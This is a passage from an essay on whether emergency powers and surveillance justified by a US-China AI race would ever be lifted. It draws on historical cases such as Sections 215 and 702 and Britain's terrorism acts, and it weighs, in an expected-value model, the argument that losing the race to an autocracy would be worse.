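All four tests are easier to meet if the race comes to a visible end. Ackerman similarly argues that wars between states end visibly, in a surrender, an armistice or a treaty, but the "war on terror" has no such ending, so powers that depend on it need never expire.

Some supporters of racing expect the race to end when one side gains a decisive advantage. Once the United States could impose its will on China, it would have little to fear from Chinese spies or AI and could drop the measures it had adopted against them.

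However, the public might not be able to recognise such an end. The evidence would consist of secret tests of a secret system, and officials could always say, perhaps correctly, that China might have a hidden project. A rival could also still build its own superintelligence later, so the winner would be tempted to keep its methods secret and watch anyone able to reproduce them. Above all, the people expected to give up their emergency powers would hold more power than anyone before them. They might give them up, as Sulla did, but the promise that the measures are temporary would depend on their goodwill.

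Others think that each advance opens a new race, as the atomic bomb led to the hydrogen bomb and OpenAI's reasoning model to DeepSeek's. If this continues, there will always be a next model to fear, and the emergency will never end. A surveillance system justified by the race would then be permanent in practice, even if it had a sunset clause. Secrecy about training methods could still be temporary, because each generation of methods could become public as the next replaced it.

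The end of the race is a poor expiry date for the measures, whether the countries are racing for a general lead in technology or for superintelligence. A race for a general lead has no obvious finish, since the country behind can keep trying to catch up. Superintelligence might end the race, but only by giving the winner so much power that nobody else could force it to lift the measures.

A government can tie a measure to a particular event instead. Officials could keep the details of an encryption flaw secret until engineers replace the weak systems, or screen a laboratory's staff more closely until investigators find out who copied its weights. Measures like these can end while the race goes on. But they would do little against a rival whose threat grows steadily, without a single triggering event, which is how many supporters of racing see China.

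## Whether emergency powers have receded in practice

Lincoln expected Americans to recover their liberties after the Civil War, and in the North he was largely right. Other governments have promised to restore liberties and have done so only in part, or not at all. Premise 4 says that the damage from racing lasts, and whether that is true depends a good deal on which emergency powers have ended and which have stayed.

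### Powers that ended

The Sedition Act of May 1918 made it a crime to use "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the American government, flag or armed forces during the war. It amended the Espionage Act of 1917, and prosecutors brought about 2,000 cases under the two laws. Eugene Debs, the Socialist leader, received a ten-year sentence for a speech. Congress repealed the Sedition Act in the winter of 1920–21, a little over two years after the armistice, and rejected the attorney general's request for a peacetime version. But it kept the Espionage Act, which prosecutors now use mainly against people who leak secrets, including Edward Snowden.

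Censorship ended faster after the Second World War. The Office of Censorship, which Roosevelt set up in December 1941, employed more than 14,000 people at its peak. They read letters and cables that crossed the border, while newspapers and radio stations followed a voluntary code. The director, Byron Price, ended censorship the day after Truman announced Japan's surrender, and the office closed within three months.

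One part of the wartime system carried on in secret. Telegraph companies had been giving military censors copies of international messages, and army officers persuaded them to continue in peacetime. This began the collection of telegrams that the Church Committee exposed in the 1970s. The public had seen the censors leave and had no reason to ask whether the companies were still handing over telegrams.

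Britain was slower to give up the identity cards it had introduced in September 1939. Officials found them useful, and the police got used to demanding them. In December 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. The judges upheld his conviction, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for routinely using a wartime measure. A new government scrapped the cards in February 1952, almost seven years after the war ended.

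The largest recent test was the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments closed schools, banned gatherings and told people to stay at home. Nearly all democracies had lifted these rules by 2023. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, two years after Parliament passed it. Congress ended the U.S. national emergency over Covid-19 by law on 10 April 2023 (notes to the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*).

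Hungary's emergency powers, by contrast, have lasted. In March 2020 its parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date. Parliament withdrew that power in June, but the government declared new emergencies, and a 2022 constitutional amendment allowed a war in a neighbouring country to justify one too. The government was still renewing the war emergency in 2025.

### Powers that outlived the emergency

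In March 1933, with U.S. banks failing, Roosevelt declared a national emergency and closed every bank in the country for several days. Banks began to reopen that month, but nobody ended the emergency. Forty years later a Senate committee found it still in force, along with one that Truman had declared during the Korean War and two of Richard Nixon's, as the journalist Becky Little recounts. The committee counted about 470 laws that gave a president extra powers during an emergency. Presidents had also used the old declarations for new purposes, such as the embargo on Cuba, which relied on Truman's declaration about Korea.

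Britain's best-known case is the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which became law on 29 November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary who introduced it, called its powers "draconian". With his approval, police could hold a suspect for up to seven days without charge. Ministers could also ban people from Great Britain, including British citizens from Northern Ireland.

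Parliament had to renew the Act every six months at first and later every year, and it always did. It passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Terrorism Act 2000 then made most of the powers permanent, two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the violence that justified them. In 1998, ministers did give up the power to ban people from Great Britain.

Renewal votes worked better for a later British power. In 2006, after suicide bombers attacked London, Parliament extended the maximum detention without charge from 14 days to 28, subject to a yearly vote. A new government let the extension lapse in January 2011, and the limit returned to 14 days, still twice the seven days that Jenkins had called draconian.

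France kept many of its emergency measures after its state of emergency ended. The government declared the emergency under a law from the Algerian war, after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. Parliament extended it six times, until 1 November 2017. Police searched more than 4,000 homes without a judge's permission, and interior ministers put hundreds of people under house arrest, including climate activists who might have protested at the 2015 Paris summit.

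Two days before the emergency expired, President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that moved milder versions of these powers into ordinary law. Officials can now confine a suspect to his town, though not to his house, and need a judge's approval to search a home. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, postponed the expiry, and made them permanent in July 2021. Requiring a judge's approval is an improvement on the emergency rules, but before November 2015 officials could not confine a suspect at all without a criminal case.

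### National emergencies since 1976

The Senate committee's findings led Congress to pass the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers based on the four old emergencies. The Act also gave Congress a way to overturn new emergencies, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

Presidents can still renew an emergency every year. Congress could once end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes were unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

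The Preamble's count of 48 emergencies dates from March 2026. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) put the number in force at more than 50. By a rough estimate, about 40 others have ended. A *New York Times* analysis, reposted in beSpacific's *How Trump Used 10 Emergency Declarations to Justify Hundreds of Actions*, found that presidents declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and 2025, or about 77 over eleven terms. Two from Jimmy Carter and at least ten from Trump's second term bring the total close to 90, of which roughly 50 are still in force.

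The oldest emergencies have had the most time to end. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists the status of every emergency declared under the Act. Of the first 33, declared between November 1979 and 14 September 2001, 23 have ended, nine are still in force, and one, about Iran, seems never to have been ended or renewed. But at least five of the 23 ended only because a newer emergency served the same purpose.

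The oldest US national emergency still in force, declared during the hostage crisis in Iran, is now 47 years old. Renewal has become so routine that when another emergency about Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice came out late, policy did not visibly change. In September Trump renewed George W. Bush's emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001, which gives presidents extra powers to mobilise troops. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, who worked on a companion order about terrorist finance at the Treasury. She wrote that nobody decided it should last, but that it "became permanent anyway."

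The number of emergencies is good evidence that nobody forces presidents to end them, but it does little to show that Americans live under emergency rule. Of the first 33 emergencies, 31 involved a law that lets presidents block dealings with foreigners, mostly to impose sanctions. Few Americans would notice if the one about Sudan ended, for example. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, still considers the accumulated powers dangerous and in dire need of reform.

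Rivalry over technology has already produced emergencies of this kind. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026) announced one in August to protect the electricity grid. The order bans certain foreign-made equipment that a hostile state might use for sabotage, and Kommersant describes it as another step in Washington's response to technological threats from China. The order restricts what power companies can buy and leaves speech alone, but the emergency, like the others, will last as long as presidents renew it.

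### The lapse of Section 215

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Section 215 let the FBI ask the foreign intelligence court for an order to obtain "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage. Before that, the FBI could demand records from only four kinds of business, such as hotels and car-hire firms, and had to show specific facts that linked the person the records were about to a foreign power.

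Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists at least eight extensions, some for only a few months. Until Snowden's leaks in 2013, the public did not know that the NSA was using the section to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, but not the content of the calls. In June 2015 the section lapsed for a day before Congress renewed it and banned the bulk collection.

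Section 215 of the Patriot Act finally expired on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a three-year renewal with what the Electronic Frontier Foundation called "modest reforms", but the Senate did not agree to it in time. The Senate passed a 77-day revival on 16 March (Congressional Record, 2020), but the House went home on 27 March without taking it up (Savage, 2020, *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools*). Another attempt in May failed after Trump, who believed the FBI had spied on his campaign, threatened a veto. Congress has not revived the section, and the law on business records reads as it did on 25 October 2001.

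The lapse of Section 215 is the clearest case of a post-2001 surveillance power ending on schedule, and it counts against the claim that such powers never do. But it was easier to let this power lapse because the NSA had already shut down the smaller phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection, which had cost about $100 million and produced one significant investigation. It was also easier because the FBI can still use Section 215 for investigations that began, or possible offences that took place, before March 2020, and some investigations of terrorist groups stay open for decades.

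### Section 702, renewal by renewal

Section 702 began as a secret programme. After the 2001 attacks, the Bush administration collected international communications without going to the court that Congress had set up in 1978. The press exposed this in 2005, and in August 2007 Congress authorised a version of the programme for 180 days. Under the permanent framework, which followed in 2008, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write general procedures for choosing foreign targets abroad, and the court approves these once a year instead of approving each target.

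| Date | What Congress did | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Created Section 702 | End of 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it | End of 2017 |
| January 2018 | Renewed it with new limits on FBI searches | End of 2023 |
| December 2023 | Added a short extension to the annual defence bill | April 2024 |
| April 2024 | Renewed it with wider collection and tighter search rules | 20 April 2026 |
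| 17 April 2026 | Extended it by ten days | 30 April 2026 |
| End of April 2026 | Extended it by about six weeks | 12 June 2026 |
| 12 June 2026 | Let it expire | None |

The renewals expanded some surveillance powers and restricted others. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) shows that in 2024 Congress let agencies collect information about the international drug trade and subjected more kinds of companies to orders. The same law required FBI agents to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before most searches for Americans, and banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

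That fall may be smaller than it looks. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, the intelligence court criticised agencies for using filters to pick out particular people's messages, including Americans', without logging this as a search. The ruling is still unpublished. Collection has grown from about 89,000 foreign targets in 2013 to nearly 350,000 in 2025.

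When the two-year extension of Section 702 ran out in April 2026, Republican leaders in the House tried to pass a five-year renewal overnight and failed. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) describes the ten-day extension that followed. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it until 2029, with monthly reviews of FBI searches but no warrant requirement. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* notes that the bill would also have banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency.

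Congress passed another short extension. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the parties were "on the cusp" of a deal when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no demonstrated experience in national security, as acting director of national intelligence. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) reports that the choice made support untenable for Democrats. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill, and Section 702 expired a week later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said this was likely to be the first meaningful lapse since Congress created the law.

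Collection hardly changed after Section 702 lapsed. The court had approved a year of collection in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the law keeps such approvals in force until they expire, probably on 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in the messages collected.

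The lapse would have more effect after March, because the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target under the 1978 Act. That is hardly practical for 350,000 targets, so officials may look for another route. Six days before the law expired, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to prepare an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap.

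Congress may restore the law first. The intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked it to in November, and some members want to add a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Baratta (2026) points out in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the law. More than two dozen civil liberties groups want an open debate on requiring warrants to search surveillance data for Americans. According to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, the groups wrote in a letter that reform is more urgent now that AI is making it cheaper to analyse Americans' data in bulk. By early December Congress had not settled the matter.

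Section 702's history partly supports both sides. A programme that started as an emergency response to al-Qaeda is 25 years old and larger than ever. Yet its expiry dates forced officials to return to Congress and accept limits they had not asked for. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Senate that Section 702 is one of the few surveillance powers with an expiry date.

### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

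In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared years with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracies were 75 per cent more likely to decline during an emergency. This increase is relative, so if 4 per cent of democracies declined in an ordinary year, 7 per cent would decline in a year of emergency.

Troubled democracies declare more emergencies, which makes it hard to tell whether emergencies themselves cause decline. Suppose 20 of 100 democracies are in trouble. Each troubled one has a 10 per cent chance of declining this year, and each calm one has a 2 per cent chance, whether or not it declares an emergency. If ten troubled and ten calm countries declare one, then on average 6 per cent of the countries with an emergency will decline, compared with 3 per cent of the rest, even though the emergencies have no effect.

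Researchers can adjust for measurable problems such as poverty and civil conflict, but not easily for a president who declares an emergency because he already intends to stay in power. The emergency may still be how he stays in power, so the emergency law matters even though it isn't the original cause.

The pandemic offered a better test, because the virus reached almost every country within months, whatever its politics. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, by Magnus Lundgren and colleagues, examined 180 countries in the first half of 2020. Weak democracies that were poorly prepared for a pandemic were considerably more likely to declare an emergency than either dictatorships or robust democracies. The number of deaths made no significant difference. The selection problem therefore appeared even when the danger was the same everywhere.

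Amanda Edgell and colleagues scored how far 144 countries broke democratic standards in their pandemic measures, for example by setting no time limit or by silencing reporters. In *Pandemic backsliding* (2021), they found no sign that governments that broke these standards kept more people alive. This also bears on premise 2, as another case of governments adopting harsh measures that did not help.

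About nine in ten constitutions provide for emergencies. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored how much power these provisions give the executive and how easily a government can declare an emergency. *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022) compares these scores with what happened after natural disasters. Human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare, and more people died where it gave the executive more power, even in disasters of similar severity. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and the explanation they found most plausible is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Another possible explanation is that badly governed countries tend to write such constitutions.

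None of this research tracks whether a particular power lapsed, and many of the democracies it covers are younger or weaker than the United States. It supports a modest version of premise 4, in which democracies are at higher risk during an emergency, especially where the rules are loose, but most get through it.

### The ratchet effect

The best-known explanation of why emergency powers persist comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew through a ratchet effect. Government expands in a crisis, then shrinks only part of the way back, so each crisis starts from a higher level than the last. Employees of the new agencies want to keep their jobs, businesses learn to profit from the new rules, and courts leave precedents behind. Higgs put most weight on ideology, arguing that citizens who have lived with a power come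 to think of it as normal.

Federal spending fits the pattern. It rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then settled at around $3 billion a year in the 1920s. Prices had risen by about 60 per cent, which explains only part of the increase. In 1943 Congress also made employers deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and they still do. But much of the extra spending in the 1920s went on war debt and veterans, which few people would call a loss of liberty. Higgs's theory is about the size and scope of government, and a government can grow without becoming harder to vote out.

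The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule attacked the ratchet in a 2003 article, *Accommodating Emergencies*, and again in their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They asked why voters who demand new powers when frightened could not demand their repeal once calm. They also pointed out that Americans have far more freedom of speech now than in 1798, when Congress made it a crime to defame the president. If the ratchet had tightened with each of the many wars since then, they would have less. Posner and Vermeule added that a measure may outlast its emergency because it works, in which case the country should have adopted it sooner.

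They are right about speech, where every later major war has brought fewer prosecutions than the First World War. Abuses in the Cold War even led to a lasting restriction on surveillance, the 1978 law. But their first point underrates how one-sided the politics can be. Thousands of officials rely on Section 702 every day, while an American whose messages they have read almost never finds out. And no one can tell whether a secret power survives because it works. The phone-records programme ran for years before outsiders could check it, and it turned out to have achieved very little.

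### Why some powers ended and others stayed

The ratchet evidently holds for some powers and fails for others, and the cases differ in a fairly regular way.

| Power | Did most people feel it? | Did a permanent agency want it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American wartime censorship | Yes | No, the office was temporary | Ended in 1945 |
| British identity cards | Yes | Yes, the police | Ended in 1952 |
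| Pandemic restrictions | Yes | Rarely | Mostly ended by 2023 |
| Collection of telegrams | No | Yes | Lasted until 1975 |
| Britain's 1974 terrorism powers | No, mainly Irish people | Yes | Mostly permanent since 2000 |
| French searches and confinement | No, mainly Muslims | Yes | Milder versions permanent since 2021 |
| Section 215 | No | Less and less | Lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | No | Yes | Law lapsed in 2026, collection continues |

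Whether emergency powers recede seems to depend most on how much they burden the majority. Voters who had to queue, carry a card or stay indoors wanted the restrictions lifted, and politicians had good reason to lift them. Irish people in Birmingham and Muslims in the suburbs of Paris were too few to put the same pressure on politicians. Visibility also matters, because people don't campaign against a programme they haven't heard of, but it isn't enough alone, since the British and French powers were public from the first day.

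An agency that outlives the emergency will usually ask to keep the power. Byron Price had no such agency and seems to have been glad to close his office. A majority can overrule an agency when it is annoyed enough, as it did over identity cards, though that took almost seven years. An expiry date helps only when somebody is willing to let the power end. Parliament renewed the 1974 Act for a quarter of a century, whereas Congress let Section 215 lapse once the NSA had lost interest and the president had turned against it.

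Eight cases can't prove a rule, especially since famous abuses are easier to find than powers that quietly expired. Section 702 may also become an exception. If Congress does not reinstate it and the collection stops in March, a power that most people never noticed will have ended against the agencies' wishes, partly because of its expiry date and partly because of an unpopular appointment.

Of the measures a government might adopt in an AI race, domestic surveillance looks most like the emergency powers that have lasted. Most people would not notice a system that reads messages for signs of sympathy with China. It would mainly harm Chinese Americans and people who work in AI, and the agencies that ran it would still exist after the race ended. Rationing computer chips to supply the leading laboratories first would be different, because thousands of businesses would feel the shortage and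 complain until it ended.

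## The reply that losing to an autocracy would be worse

A government might build a surveillance system for the AI race and never dismantle it. Someone who wants to win the race can admit this and still reject premise 5 by saying that defeat would be worse. Nitze's group made the same argument about the Soviet Union in 1950, and leading members of the Trump administration now make it about China.

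### What supporters of the race fear

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for this reply in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay. His example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He expects the side in the lead to be able to find a rival's submarines and destroy its nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

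A dictator with such power would also have robot police that never refused an order, and AI that checked every citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, and that he believes in democracy because it lets people experiment and correct their mistakes, so his case doesn't depend on American values being better. He concedes that the Chinese Communist Party might behave responsibly even with superintelligence, but he thinks the history of similar dictatorships gives little reason to count on it.

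Vice-President JD Vance has described losing the AI race as becoming dependent on an autocracy. SpaceWar reported that in Paris in February 2025 he warned other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". That May, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*, he said that if America paused AI over safety, it might find itself "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI that the People's Republic of China controls.

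On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", and suggested that even America's large defence budget would not protect it. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* notes that he seemed to be answering Americans who don't want data centres near their homes. He also ruled out a pause because "China won't pause", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. But in a clip played in June on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), he said that China was "trailing substantially". These claims are consistent, since he could think a Chinese win unlikely and still think it would be disastrous.

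In a Department of War memo of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth claimed that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". (Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) His claim is only about how fast the armed forces should adopt AI, and the memo doesn't mention China or superintelligence. Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He gave no estimate of either risk. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the speed of adoption instead of reliability. Hegseth was proposing to give up some caution, not liberty, so even if he is right about weapons, that wouldn't justify surveillance of citizens.

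### Five ways to lose

Aschenbrenner, Vance and Bessent have very different outcomes in mind when they talk about losing.

The mildest defeat would leave the United States with a slightly weaker model than China's. This could easily happen, since only months separate the two countries' best models. American companies would lose sales, but elections and courts would continue as before. American laboratories have led for years, and their lead has not let the United States dictate to China.

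Economic dependence would be more serious, and it partly exists already. When Beijing restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week because of a magnet shortage. NDTV Profit reports that the Chinese commentator Victor Gao has said China's "grip on rare earth control" will stop the United States from using AI for evil. Dependence on software is easier to escape. Anyone who has downloaded an open Chinese model can keep running it whatever Beijing does, though its answers may still follow the Party's line on Taiwan. Vance's word "enslaved" would better describe a country that relied on Chinese chips or online services than one that used downloaded models.

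If China gained military superiority, the United States could no longer expect to win a war against it. Taiwan's 23 million people would probably suffer first. The Gulf War shows what a large technological lead can achieve, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and nobody has shown that AI can compress decades of military progress into a few years. The United States also had far better weapons than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed in both wars.

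A stronger rival might instead dictate another country's policies without governing it. Small Wars Journal (2026) predicts that the winner of the AI race will be able to subvert its adversaries and shape the world order. (It also warns that AI surveillance in the name of national security could lead democracies into "authoritarianism by different names".) Finland was in something like the loser's position after the Soviet Union defeated it in 1944. It gave up about a tenth of its territory and paid reparations, and for decades its politicians and newspapers avoided offending Moscow. In 1973 parliament extended President Urho Kekkonen's term by four years without an election, partly to reassure the Soviet government. But Finland kept its courts and its competitive elections, and it grew rich. So Nitze's group was wrong to claim that defeat by a totalitarian state is always total.

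Estonia lost its democracy in 1934, when its leader, Konstantin Päts, declared an emergency, jailed opponents and later banned political parties. The Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940 and deported more than 20,000 Estonians in March 1949 alone. Estonia did not regain independence until 1991. Life under Päts was clearly better than life under Stalin, which supports the view that defeat can be much worse than repression at home, though Päts's repression did nothing to prevent the defeat.

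No public evidence shows that China plans to rule the United States. It does claim Taiwan, and its treatment of Hong Kong is a warning. In 2021 Beijing cut the directly elected seats in the city's legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90. But ruling a distant nuclear power would take a decisive advantage. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, treats such an advantage as one scenario among several in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*. In that scenario, if superintelligence is close and rivals find it hard to catch up, the first country to reach it gains an "enduring advantage".

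There is therefore good evidence that losing the race would leave the United States with a weaker model and some economic dependence, and reasonable evidence that it would leave the country militarily inferior in a war near China. Weaker countries have been coerced, but coercion of a nuclear power is much more speculative. The claim that the United States would fall under foreign rule depends almost entirely on forecasts about superintelligence.

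### Who would be worse off

People in democracies have the most freedom to lose. People in China already live under the Party, so its victory would not take free elections away from them. They might well suffer from the AI policing that Aschenbrenner describes, but the Party could build that even if it came second. An American victory would protect them only if the United States then denied China powerful AI or forced political change there, and being first does not guarantee either.

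Elsewhere the difference varies widely. People in Taiwan and South Korea have strong reasons to fear Chinese dominance. For many people in Latin America or Africa, the choice is between two foreign suppliers. Telos' *The geopolitical risks of artificial intelligence* predicts that the leading powers will impose their standards and platforms on other countries, whichever power is ahead. Gallup has found that more people worldwide disapprove than approve of US leadership, and the same is true of China's.

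Some people doubt that a Chinese superintelligence would be much worse than an American one, even for Americans. A party obsessed with keeping power has a strong motive to stop an AI that nobody controls, and it already supervises its companies closely. The point about motive is fair, but autocracies are bad at hearing about their own mistakes. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. An engineer who noticed a dangerous model might expect similar treatment for reporting it.

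The sceptics also argue that whoever controlled an American superintelligence might, like an autocrat, refuse to give up power. Aschenbrenner can answer that Americans can correct their leaders, as they showed in November when they gave the Democrats both houses of Congress. That is the best reason to expect an American victory to be better. But the more the government weakens this ability in order to win, the less its victory would differ from an autocracy's.

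### When the measures are worth adopting

A more general version of the earlier example, again with invented scores, shows what must be true for the reply to work. An intact victory still scores 100, and a country that is independent but has lost its free institutions scores 0. Let *D* be the score of a victory damaged by the measures, and *L* the score of defeat. The measures raise the chance of winning from 60 to 75 per cent.

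Refusing the measures is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × *L* on average. Adopting them is worth 0.75 × *D* + 0.25 × *L*. Adopting them is therefore better if

*D* > *L* + 0.8 × (100 − *L*).

The damaged victory must keep more than 80 per cent of the gap between defeat and an intact victory. That figure is the old chance of winning divided by the new one.

| How bad defeat would be | *L* | The measures pay if *D* is above |
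|---|---|---|
| The country keeps much of its freedom | 40 | 88 |
| As bad as losing free institutions at home | 0 | 80 |
| Much worse than that | −100 | 60 |
| A catastrophe | −1,000 | −120 |

A catastrophic enough defeat would justify almost anything that made it sufficiently less likely. If defeat scores −1,000, a government should accept even a victory that leaves its people worse off than an ordinary home-grown dictatorship would. Under the strong conclusion, which puts *D* at 0, the measures are still worth taking once *L* falls below −400.

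The result depends heavily on how much the measures help. If they raise the chance of winning only from 60 to 62 per cent, the damaged victory must keep about 97 per cent of the gap. With *L* at −100, *D* would then have to be above about 94, compared with 60 before. A country that is already far ahead also has less to gain. If Bessent is right that China trails substantially, American measures might raise the chance from 90 to 95 per cent, and *D* would have to be above about 89. A measure that makes defeat more likely, such as secrecy that drives away good researchers, looks harder to justify the worse defeat would be.

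The score for defeat is itself an average over the five ways to lose. Two people could agree on how bad each one is and still disagree about the measures:

| Kind of defeat | Score | Chance, if a decisive advantage is unlikely | Chance, if it is fairly likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly weaker model | 90 | 50% | 37% |
| Economic dependence | 70 | 25% | 25% |
| Military inferiority | 50 | 15% | 15% |
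| Coercion | 20 | 7% | 7% |
| Foreign rule | −1,000 | 3% | 16% |
| Average, or *L* | | about 41 | about −100 |

If the measures would reduce the value of victory to 75, the first person should refuse them and the second accept them. They disagree only about whether foreign rule would follow 3 or 16 per cent of defeats, and neither has much evidence. A critic still can't ignore the possibility of foreign rule, since even a 3 per cent chance takes 30 points off the average.

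### What the calculation leaves out

A country that adopts the measures may lose anyway, and then it suffers both the defeat and the damage. This matters most for mild defeats, because a country with a slightly weaker model would still have its own surveillance system. If the damage lowers a defeat's score from 40 to 20, *D* has to be above about 95 instead of 88.

Making an American victory more likely might also provoke the preventive war that Rendall and colleagues fear. Gao says that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Chinese leaders who believed Aschenbrenner's prediction about nuclear weapons would have a reason to attack first.

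Racing harder could also lead to AI that nobody controls. Aschenbrenner takes this risk seriously and thinks a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, argues that the "Free World" should win but accepts that existential risks remain whoever wins. Even a small added risk can make refusing the measures the better choice. With *D* at 80 and *L* at −100, adopting the measures is worth 35 points and refusing them 20. If the measures add a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that scores −1,000, adopting them is worth about 14.

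The estimates may be wrong, and some people who supply them have an interest in the answer. Transformer reports that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a New York Times podcast, *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, that the two countries' goals for AI are so different that it is hard to call their rivalry a race. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. An official who puts *L* at −100 when it is really 40 will accept measures that reduce the value of victory to 70, though only measures that keep it above 88 should be acceptable. Governments can also underestimate a threat, as Britain did with Hitler in the 1930s.

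People who treat rights as side constraints would reject the whole method, however the sum comes out.

The calculation also treats the measures as a single package, though a government can adopt some without the others. Jordan Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, calls the race with China existential, but warns that if Americans automate their armed forces and executive branch without upgrading their checks and balances, they "may never be free again". Perhaps guarding model weights and vetting staff would raise the chance of winning from 60 to 74 per cent and reduce the value of victory only to 97, while adding mass surveillance would raise the chance to 75 per cent and reduce the value to 80. If defeat is worth −100, the full package has an expected value of 35, compared with about 46 without mass surveillance.

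## Whether losing would be permanent

Foreign rule would be the worst result of losing the AI race, especially if it were permanent. In 1958 Sidney Hook and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell had a similar dispute about communism in a series of articles in *The New Leader*, an American magazine. Russell thought that if the West had to choose, it should accept communist rule rather than fight a nuclear war, because communist rule, unlike human extinction, would eventually end.

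### Russell and Hook

In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalled that Hook thought it would be better for the human race to end than for Russia to rule the world. Russell replied that nobody knows the future, and that as long as people survive, it may be immensely better than the past. His example was the Mongol Empire, where only a generation separated the horrible Genghis Khan from the admirable Kublai Khan. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples to the contrary, and that his own appeal to hope "was not a logical argument".

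Russell had given a firmer reason four years earlier, in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*. The blog Reading Russell (2010) summarises a chapter in which the Soviet Union wins a world war and occupies the United States and Western Europe. Russell thought holding down such a large and hostile population was a task that "the resources of terrorism and secret police would soon find beyond their powers". He expected the Soviet empire to collapse, but he also expected a long period of turmoil as people in the West took revenge.

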